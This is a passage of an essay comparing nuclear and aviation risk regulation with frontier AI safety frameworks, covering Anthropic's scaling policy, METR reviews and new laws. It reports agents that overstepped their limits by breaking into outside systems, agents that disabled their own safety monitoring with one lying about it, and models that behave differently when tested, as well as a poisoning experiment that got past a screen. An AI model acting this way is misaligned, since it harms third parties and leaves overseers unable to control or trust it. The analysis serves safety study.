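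Under the 1962 siting calculation, a reactor of Three Mile Island's size (about 2,770 thermal megawatts) would hold 70 million curies of iodine-131. A quarter of that would stay airborne in the building, and a leak of 0.1 percent a day would release about 17,000 curies on the first day. The presidential commission that investigated the accident estimated that about 15 curies of iodine escaped. Most of the rest stayed in water, as it had when engineers destroyed SPERT-I. The regulators of 1962 had therefore overestimated the iodine release about a thousandfold for an accident in which the core melted and the containment held.

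Containments at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant did not hold in March 2011. An earthquake cut off grid power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the emergency generators. Three cores melted, and hydrogen leaked out and exploded in the surrounding buildings. All three reactors that melted had General Electric's Mark I containment, which is much smaller than Three Mile Island's. Rasmussen's team had studied an American plant with the same type of containment and had identified a complete loss of power as an important route to a meltdown. The NRC did not issue a rule on such blackouts until 1988.

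The early American rules were much better at limiting the harm from a meltdown than at preventing one. They did not prevent the fire at Browns Ferry from disabling duplicate equipment, or an ordinary valve fault from destroying a reactor at Three Mile Island. The containment at Three Mile Island limited the harm from that accident, which is some evidence for using several layers of protection. But the Ergen task force was right to warn that a melted core might also breach the containment building.

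### Counting accidents that almost happened

Lewis and colleagues had recommended analysing real events as carefully as imaginary ones. The NRC started a programme to do so in the summer of 1979, according to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Minarick and Kukielka published its first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982). They reviewed the fault reports that plant owners had filed between 1969 and 1979 and found 52 significant events.

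For each event, analysts take the failures that occurred as given and estimate the probability that the remaining safety systems would have failed too. If a fire knocks out all the emergency cooling and the last improvised pump had a one-in-five chance of failing, the event counts as a fifth of an accident. Three Mile Island counts as a full accident. Analysts then add up these values and divide by the number of reactor-years to get an accident rate based on near misses as well as accidents.

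The estimated rate was between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission summary attributes much of it to three events: Three Mile Island, the Browns Ferry fire and a loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California. The estimate was controversial because it was so high, at least 34 times Rasmussen's.

The observed rate was also uncertain, because it rested on one meltdown in the roughly 430 reactor-years that American plants had run by the end of 1979. At the usual 95 percent confidence, that record is compatible with any rate from one in 77 to one in 17,000 per reactor-year. Rasmussen's estimate falls just outside this range. If he was right, the chance of a meltdown by then was about 2 percent. Either the United States was very unlucky, or its plants were more dangerous than he had calculated.

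| Estimate or record | Event | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Experts polled for WASH-740, 1957 | Catastrophic release | About 1 in 1 million |
| AEC, 1971 | Any accident worse than the design basis | About 1 in 100 million |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million |
| Precursor study, 1982 | Severe core damage | 1 in 590 to 1 in 220 |
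| World record to date | Core melt at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl or Fukushima | About 1 in 7,000 |

The rate in the last row is based on three accidents in a little over 20,000 reactor-years. Counting Fukushima's three reactors separately raises it to about one in 4,000 reactor-years. Either way, the observed rate is higher than Rasmussen's estimate for a core melt, though not enormously, and far higher than the AEC's 1971 figure.

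The one-in-a-million figure for a catastrophic release is harder to judge. Chernobyl and Fukushima both released large amounts of radioactivity. If the risk were one in a million per reactor-year, the chance of two or more such accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be only about one in 5,000, so the figure is almost certainly too low for the world's reactors as a whole. But the AEC never approved a reactor like Chernobyl's, which had no full containment. American plants have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years without a large release. By the rule of three, that record supports an upper bound of only about one in 1,700 per reactor-year, so the 1957 figure remains unproved for American plants.

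Rasmussen's team was closer to the truth about consequences. Chernobyl killed about 30 people within months, and no one at Fukushima died of acute radiation sickness. The team's estimate of land loss was less accurate. They thought the largest accident might force people to leave 290 square miles. The evacuated area around Fukushima was over 400 square miles, although three reactors contributed to it.

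American plants have also become safer since 1979. The NRC required owners to look for weaknesses with the same tree diagrams, and the owners made more than 500 improvements. When the NRC repeated the study in 1990 with 15 more years of data, the results were similar to Rasmussen's but somewhat better. No American core has melted since Three Mile Island.

### Numerical targets in aviation

Aviation regulators adopted numerical targets when they had to judge systems that could crash an aircraft by themselves. In the early 1960s, Britain's Air Registration Board had to judge automatic landing, which airlines wanted for foggy airports. Pilots had a fatal accident in about one landing in a million. The Board required the automatic system to be ten times safer, with no more than one in ten million. A BEA Trident made the first automatic touchdown on a passenger flight in June 1965.

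Nobody could demonstrate a rate of one in ten million by counting accidents, since that would take 30 million landings without one, so engineers calculated it from the reliability of the parts. Suppose an aircraft has three autopilot channels, each of which fails once in 1,000 hours, and any two can outvote the third. In the last 30 seconds of a landing, each channel has about a one in 120,000 chance of failing. The chance that two of the three fail is then about one in five billion, far better than the target. But if a shared fault disables two channels once in a million landings, the risk is ten times the target. General Electric's estimate for reactor shutdown has the same weakness.

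In 1970 the United States adopted a general rule that any failure which would prevent continued safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable". In its 1982 guidance, the FAA interpreted this as about one in a billion per flying hour. Regulators derived this number from the rate of serious airliner accidents, which was about one per million hours. Failures of onboard systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators guessed that an aircraft had about 100 different ways to fail catastrophically, so they allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

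The target applies only to failures that the manufacturer classes as catastrophic. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a faulty sensor could make a control system push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing gave this failure a less severe rating because it assumed that pilots would recognise and counter it within seconds. Two crews could not do so, and their crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. The aircraft had made roughly half a million flights by then, so its fatal accident rate was about four per million.

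That was about as bad as the first jets. According to Airbus's statistical surveys, the first generation, which includes the 707 and the DC-8, had about three fatal accidents per million flights over their working lives. For the newest generation, the rate is about 0.1 or lower. Design accounts for only part of this thirtyfold improvement. Airports got better landing aids, airlines trained crews in simulators, and from the 1970s a device warned pilots when they were about to fly into the ground. The officials of 1958 had approved aircraft far more dangerous than today's, and the industry made them safer largely by investigating crashes.

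### Downer's argument about jets and reactors

In *Rational Accidents*, the sociologist John Downer argues that this is the only way anyone has ever learned that a complex machine is extremely reliable. Every test depends on judgments about whether it resembles real use, and every calculation depends on judgments about which failures are independent. Most of these judgments are sound, but if a machine is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours, almost all of them must be, and further testing cannot establish that they are. Some accidents will therefore result from beliefs that were reasonable but wrong. De Havilland's trust in its Comet test section fits this description.

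According to Downer, the service record is how regulators know that jets are safe. Airliners fly tens of millions of times a year, investigators study every crash, and manufacturers change their designs slowly, so most of what they learned from the last model still applies to the next. The formal calculations get the credit, but they would be of little use without this record. He concludes that regulators cannot know reactors are safe in the same way, because there are few reactors, they differ from one another, and the public will not tolerate the accidents that regulators would need to learn from.

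Investigators could expect to learn from jet accidents much sooner than from reactor meltdowns. A fleet of 500 early jets, each making 1,500 flights a year, would have had about two fatal accidents a year at the first generation's accident rate. At the rate Rasmussen predicted, 400 reactors would have one meltdown every 50 years on average, and the plants would have closed before investigators could study even a handful.

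The argument is weaker where it treats only full-scale accidents as lessons. Reactors produce many small faults, and the precursor programme showed how much these can reveal. Browns Ferry and Davis-Besse exposed weaknesses without melting any fuel. Near misses can show that a reactor is likely to melt much more often than once in a million years, which is often what a regulator needs to know, though they cannot confirm a rate that low. Changing designs slowly does not fully protect against accidents either, since the 737 MAX was a modification of one of the world's most familiar aircraft.

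Downer's argument also applies less to containment than to the reactor. If a disaster requires both a core melt and a separate containment failure, neither has to be nearly as rare as the disaster itself. A few decades of records from a large fleet are enough to check a claimed rate of one in a few thousand per year. The difficulty is showing that the two failures are independent, which they were not at Fukushima.

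### How far testing can go

Two papers published in 1993 described the limits of testing mathematically. Butler and Finelli, whose estimates of testing time appear early in this history, also considered whether engineers could avoid these limits by having separate teams write versions of a program and choosing the output by vote. They concluded that this did not help prove the combined system's reliability. Experiments had shown that independent teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and measuring how rarely two versions fail together would take as much testing as measuring the reliability of one extremely reliable program.

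Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), asked what a person should believe after watching a system run without failure. Someone who starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate, and has seen the system run for a time t₀ without failing, should put the chance that it survives a further time t at

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a given time without failure has only an even chance of running that long again without one, so ten years without a failure give an even chance of another ten. To be 99 percent sure of surviving the next 10 hours takes 990 hours of failure-free running, which is practical. Even a 50 percent chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, such as good working methods and experience with similar products,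 but did not think it could fill so large a gap.

One reply, which Littlewood and others later developed themselves, is that engineers start with some opinion about how reliable a system is. A short program that someone has checked very carefully may contain no faults, in which case it will never fail. If an expert is 90 percent sure of this and the program then runs for ten years without failing, the chance that it fails in the next ten is at most about 2.6 percent, whatever the failure rate would be if it did contain a fault. For someone who started with no opinion, the chance would be 50 percent. The improvement depends entirely on the expert's 90 percent confidence, though, and a perfectly written program can still be dangerous if its specification is mistaken, as with the 737 MAX, whose software did what Boeing had specified.

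For aircraft software, regulators stopped asking for a failure probability and instead require stricter development and checking where a fault would do more harm. They keep the one-in-a-billion target for hardware mainly because it forces designers to look for single faults that could bring down an aircraft. Lewis and colleagues defended fault trees on similar grounds, recommending that the NRC use them to find how accidents could unfold, even where the data were too poor to estimate how often they would occur.

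## How frontier AI developers judge harms that have not yet occurred

Frontier AI developers have no failure rates from which to calculate the chance of a catastrophe, so they imagine a severe harm, work out what abilities a model would need to cause it, and test for those abilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a version of this method in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

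### Setting the thresholds

Two of the policy's four capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

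The third threshold concerns misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. AI companies rely on their own models for much of their internal work, so a misaligned model might tamper with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety.

The fourth danger is the automation of AI research, which could quickly bring on all the others. Anthropic considers the threshold for this danger met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. It measures the doubling against the fastest progress it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

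Doubling the pace of progress is a more demanding test than it sounds. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double the pace, it would make two years of progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Making every researcher twice as productive might not achieve this, because experiments would still have to wait for computers.

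### From tests to a decision

In July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was an unreleased one that its *Risk Report* (2026) calls Model 2. The company publishes such a report every three to six months, covering all released models and any unreleased ones that significantly increase the risk from misalignment or automated research. A company can already be using an unreleased model to help build its successor, so a check made only at release could come too late.

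Anthropic tests both what a model can do and how it tends to behave. If a model fails a test of ability, the testers may not have brought out its full ability. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that some early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. In tests of behaviour, a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, which the Risk Report lists among its limitations.

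The safeguards depend on the harm. To prevent weapons misuse, Anthropic planned to vet customers who needed fewer restrictions, screen requests and answers in real time, search for misuse afterwards, and quickly fix any way around the screening. A developer can also keep a model in-house or offer it first to selected users. Model 2 was used only inside Anthropic, so the company relied on monitoring, restricted computing environments and reviews of proposed code.

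Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors. They need approval from both only if their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway.

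The first version of the policy, in 2023, had stricter written terms. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, reasoning that if one careful company stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay a model that crosses the research threshold, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model.

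The policy advocate Nathan Calvin said the change abandoned the promise to slow down or stop. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) recounts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary flexibility. Amodei also listed safety decisions that had cost the company money, including a delay to its Mythos model.

### Arguing that a model is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a broad conclusion into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so reviewers can see which claims the conclusion depends on. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is an early example. It rated the risk that models' own misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible".

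Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report bases its argument about misalignment on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The third is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports the third claim with its experience of earlier models and of deliberately adversarial training processes, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. Other claims address whether the safeguards would limit the harm if a model were misaligned.

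These supports could share a weakness. If a model can recognise tests, its behaviour in them may have misled its testers, and so may its predecessors' behaviour. Anthropic rated the overall misalignment risk as "low", up from "very low" in February, although it thought the evidence could still support the earlier rating.

Researchers can check some of this evidence by deliberately giving a small model a flaw and seeing whether their methods find or remove it. They call such a model a "model organism", by analogy with biologists' fruit flies. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) had Claude write training data intended to make a small research model misaligned. After enough attempts, some of the data passed a safety screen and still made the model misaligned. The experiment exposed a gap in the screen before it had led to harm. But a planted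 flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

A developer could also set a numerical risk threshold, meaning the highest probability of a given harm that it will accept. Anthropic's policy has no such number for a catastrophe, and one would be hard to apply. Suppose a developer set the limit at an added chance of one in 10,000 a year of a mass-casualty biological attack. If ten groups a year try to mount one, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding unaided, a model that raises each group's chance by a tenth would reach the limit. Developers can estimate that increase by comparing how people do on a related task with and without the model, and Amodei wrote that some biological trials had produced concerning results. But nobody has good figures for the number of groups or their chance of success, and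 a tenfold error in either makes the estimate of added risk ten times too high or too low.

### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have all built laws partly on these company frameworks.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

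New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the California law but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", test the models and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission could fine developers from August 2026. The requirement for a written safety framework comes from a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act.

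None of these laws requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a model, as some proposals modelled on nuclear and aviation regulation would. Anthropic describes its main policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. Calvin complained that this framework is weaker and contains nothing binding about models used inside the company, where Model 2 was running.

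### What outside reviewers found

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In May 2026 it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's February report had not established this (METR, 2026). The report relied on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

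METR's review of the August report was not much more favorable. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based it, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm, and less because of the safeguards and Anthropic's training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

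This agreement is awkward because an argument based on what a model cannot do weakens each time a company builds a better model.

METR published two further documents on 5 November, after examining Anthropic's research much more closely. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its work significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

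For October, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. As Brinsa recounts, they would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase. A composite of benchmark scores gave a rate of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9. With a range this wide, measurement alone could not show whether the company was above or below a threshold of 2.

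Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a real concern if faster progress is itself the danger, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. METR's own access improved in October, when Anthropic began giving METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026).

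### Acting on a forecast or a failed test

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its public share offering that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allowed this because its wording was "observe or expect".

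Declaring the threshold met did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company must now get an outside review whenever a Risk Report on such a model omits information that readers need to judge the risk. Its policy also links the threshold to stronger security and fuller records of model development. A threshold based on expectation gives a company time to prepare these measures, but outsiders are even less able to check a forecast than a measurement. Anthropic had warned in February that ruling out its earlier research threshold was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it liked.

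OpenAI has given up a release because of test results. In August it paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests found large gains in coding and hacking ability, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

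The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a product. Nobody will find out what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done in public use, so the decision can't be used to judge whether the standard was set at the right level.

### A record of smaller failures

AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, have already caused incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July another OpenAI agent, which the company was testing, hacked the AI firm Hugging Face. X-Risk Daily reported that OpenAI said in August it would slow its development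 of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Later that month it described two more, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said that this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

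Claude models have also broken into other organisations' systems. In four cases, an outside partner had built a hacking test and told Claude that it was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the model connected to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of these cases. It missed a set of records containing the fourth, which dated from January and was found only in August. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by that search. The review found no other case as serious.

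People disagreed about what had gone wrong. Anthropic first told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that letter, which was also among Calvin's complaints. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second explanation fits better with a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and it still took unauthorised actions.

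Incidents like these can show which failures recur. Several involve an agent that exceeded its authority to finish an ordinary job, and developers can look for this tendency in the next model. In simulations, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found related behaviour, such as agents secretly changing code or helping users commit fraud. The incidents also show how long a failure can go unnoticed, as Anthropic's fourth case did for about seven months.

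They are much less useful for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. If the 481 million transcripts were independent trials and the search had missed nothing, the rule of three would put the rate of incidents worse than the four known ones at less than about one in 160 million transcripts. But Anthropic's search looked only for signs of internet access, so it could not have found a model secretly sabotaging research on an internal machine. The four incidents also happened during tests with the usual protections against hacking switched off, so they are evidence of how the models behave but not of how well those protections work.

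These cases also provide little evidence about weapons. An agent that oversteps during a routine task is a different problem from a person who sets out to misuse a model, and the safeguards against the two are mostly different. Even for misalignment, the small harm so far is only mildly reassuring, because a more capable model with the same tendencies might do much more harm.

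## Does the reactor and jet precedent carry over to frontier AI?

The objection to regulating frontier AI through safety plans is that nobody can tell a good plan from a bad one. The argument is that safety plans work at refineries, airlines and power stations because past accidents have shown which hazards to list and how much protection each one needs, whereas frontier AI has no such record of catastrophes.

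Many people who want AI regulated accept that there is little data on how it fails. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approving AI models much as the FAA approves aircraft, acknowledges that drug regulators have a century of data on harm and near-harm, while no similar record exists for AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) notes that probabilistic risk assessment usually relies on failure data and well-understood behaviour, whereas AI systems behave in novel ways. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers without data may have to rely on expert opinion, and researchers have hardly studied how far to trust it in this field.

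The historical reply is an objection to the first premise. *Book Review*, an online review of Wellock's history *Safe Enough?*, says that most safety rules come from experience, but the AEC had no nuclear accidents to learn from, so it asked designers to build reactors that could survive the worst accident that might realistically happen. This overstates the lack of accidents a little, because a few research reactors had already failed and jet bombers had crashed. But nobody could have calculated an accident rate for power reactors or jet airliners from those events, and regulators approved both anyway.

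So regulation does not have to wait for an accident record, though this doesn't settle whether the early regulators judged well or whether their methods suit AI. The objection also goes too far, because critics already judge AI safety plans. MIRI, a research institute that thinks superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) that the companies' plans leave dangerous gaps. METR found specific faults in Anthropic's reports. A reviewer can see that a plan skips a step without knowing how often catastrophes happen, but it is much harder to confirm that a plan with no visible faults is good enough.

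### Counterexample or template

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of the subject areas it covers concern the early atomic bomb, rivalry between states, or treaties. A newer, smaller group of works covers domestic safety regulation. These works are fairly optimistic, and several call for a single outside regulator with a clear mandate.

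Critics cited in the review say nuclear weapons and AI are too different to compare usefully. They argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is general-purpose software that private companies develop quickly and inspectors can hardly detect. Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful even if the technologies aren't closely similar, because history also offers concepts, warnings and examples of radical proposals that governments once took seriously.

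That defence is enough for the historical reply, which needs only a counterexample. It does not help someone who wants to copy a method, because a method works only where the conditions it relied on still hold. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* adds that people negotiated the line between safe and dangerous uses of nuclear technology, and that it was never simply a property of the technology. Reactor safety was negotiated in a similar way, as the ACRS and the AEC's staff bargained over how much of a melted core to assume would escape.

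### A worst case with no inventory

Reviewers could set a worst case for a reactor because they could calculate from its power how much fission product it contained, and an accident could release no more than that. Physicists also knew how fast the heat left after shutdown decays and roughly how wind dilutes a radioactive cloud, so reviewers could estimate how bad an accident might get even if they had misjudged how it would start.

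Developers can't measure anything inside an AI model that sets a similar limit on the harm it could cause. The harm depends on who uses the model and what they connect it to, and distance gives little protection because a copy can run anywhere. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts. It takes the 1975 Reactor Safety Study as an inspiration, but argues that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, and that AI developers cannot.

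This difference is real, but nuclear engineers understood their hazards less well than it suggests. They did not foresee a candle setting fire to the cables at Browns Ferry, or a crew turning down working pumps at Three Mile Island. They were much better at setting an upper limit on what the core contained than at identifying the ways it might fail.

One part of the method does carry over. The siting rule called for assuming that the core had melted, whatever the cause, and then testing the remaining protection. A developer can likewise assume that a model is misaligned, or that an attacker has got past the screening, and work out what the other safeguards would stop. This doesn't require estimating how likely misalignment is. But AI safeguards are harder to measure. Engineers could pump air into a containment building and measure how fast it leaked, but a capable model might look for a way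 out, so a computing environment that held one model may not hold its successor.

### Margins and thresholds

A safety margin needs a quantity to multiply. Aircraft engineers had the limit load, and reactor reviewers had a radiation dose. AI developers mostly have test scores, which Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe as a proxy for the source of danger and no measure of actual harm. They report one attempt to get from abilities to risk:

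P(harm) = P(the ability exists) × P(someone misuses it) × P(the misuse succeeds)

Each term is the probability of an event given that the previous event has happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the terms are 0.9, 0.01 and 0.001, which multiply to 9 in a million. If the last two could each be ten times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere between 9 in 100 million and 9 in 10,000.

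*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should have to show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. Its illustrative limit for AI-enabled biological weapons is one in 100,000. The estimate of 9 in a million would just pass, but the top of its range is 90 times the limit. A hundredfold margin would cover this, and the fiftyfold margin in the siting calculation is a precedent for such large factors. But engineers could support most of that fiftyfold margin with measurements, such as weather records, and the errors in the AI estimate could easily exceed a factor of ten.

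Several AI proposals cite nuclear safety limits as a precedent. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) would require technical teams to present a safety case to their board before passing each of a series of thresholds. It cites the American criterion that a reactor core should melt less than once in 10,000 years. *Taking control* (2023) would prohibit AI development above a certain amount of computing power without affirmative evidence of safety. It cites a nuclear limit of 0.1 percent on added cancer risk.

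The NRC's numerical safety goals don't answer the objection that AI lacks an accident record, because they came after decades of reactor operation. The NRC adopted them in 1986, almost thirty years after Shippingport started up. One goal is that living within ten miles of a plant should not raise a person's risk of dying of cancer by more than 0.1 percent. *Book Review* explains that the goals are guidelines without legal force, and that in practice the NRC treated a calculated core-damage rate below one in 10,000 years as a sign that a plant met them. By the rule of three, showing that rate from a clean record would take 30,000 reactor-years, more than the world's reactors have accumulated. Owners could calculate the rate only because they had decades of records on pumps, valves and relays, and AI has no comparable records on its parts.

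The fixed requirements of the 1960s are a better model for a technology with no failure-rate data. For example, an AI version of the single-failure criterion could require a developer to switch off any one safeguard and show that the others still stop a test attack. Like the original criterion, it would not rule out safeguards failing together from a shared cause, because two monitors built from the same model may miss the same attacks.

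Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine fixed requirements with estimates of probability. They doubt that AI can yet meet strong fixed requirements, because developers train models on data rather than designing them part by part, so nobody has a blueprint of how a model works. They want research into AI that engineers can prove is safe. The lack of a blueprint matters most for guarantees about the model itself, because a developer can meet fixed requirements for the access controls and monitoring around a model without understanding how the model works.

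The poll for WASH-740, which suggested one catastrophic accident in a million reactor-years, is a discouraging precedent for using expert opinion. Touzet and colleagues describe a narrower way to use experts. Researchers show cybersecurity specialists the hardest tasks a model can solve, then ask how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete one step of an attack. That question is easier to answer than the chance of a catastrophe, although someone still has to combine the estimates for the steps.

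### Stages and the power to refuse

*Certified Safe* has the most detailed proposal for staged approval of AI. A company planning to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would first need permission. During training, the regulator and the company would agree on requirements and a test for each. The company would run the tests, and the regulator would repeat a sample of them before deciding how the company could release the model. After release, the company would have to keep testing and report incidents.

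The hard part is listing the hazards in advance. Aviation rules require a way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit because someone imagined both pilots collapsing. *Certified Safe* concedes that nobody may be able to list the dangers of AI as thoroughly, and that harms may combine in ways no single requirement covers.

AI has an advantage over reactors because testers can examine a finished model before the company makes a decision it cannot reverse. In this respect, AI is closer to a jet with a provisional certificate. Before Fermi 1 existed, the AEC approved the site its owners had chosen near Detroit, which was the decision it could least easily reverse. An AI company can abandon a trained model and lose only money, but it cannot take back the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once it publishes them, because anyone can copy them. If it keeps the weights private, it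 can also start with a few users or limit what an agent may do, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

Low-power operation has no exact equivalent in frontier AI. Fermi 1 at 1 megawatt was much less dangerous than at 200, but a trained model has all its abilities on the first day. Testing partly trained versions helps, although *Certified Safe* warns that some abilities have appeared suddenly.

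The AEC also capped reactor size in 1973, to let experience catch up after proposed reactors had roughly doubled in size in seven years. *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had more than quadrupled every year since 2017. At that rate, it would grow 16,000-fold in seven years. A limit on computing power, like the one in *Taking control*, is the nearest equivalent to the AEC's ceiling. It is looser because better methods let developers build more capable models with the same computing power, whereas a 3,800-megawatt reactor always makes about the same amount of fission products.

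These stages mean little unless someone can refuse approval. The AEC could refuse a construction permit, and the Federal Aviation Agency could bar a jet from carrying paying passengers. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds that governments usually set the acceptable level of risk and inspect for compliance in the nuclear, aviation, food and drug industries, while AI companies mostly govern themselves. Newer laws in California, New York and the EU narrow this gap but do not require a licence. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the $500 million in annual revenue at which the law's main duties begin.

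Insurers can also refuse to cover a new technology. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that the risks of advanced AI look as large and uncertain as those of nuclear power when it was new, and that lawmakers should assign clear liability and require insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to study the risks and demand safer designs. The nuclear precedent is less encouraging, because when private insurers limited their cover for reactors, Congress added government cover through the Price-Anderson Act, so the insurers' caution did not slow construction.

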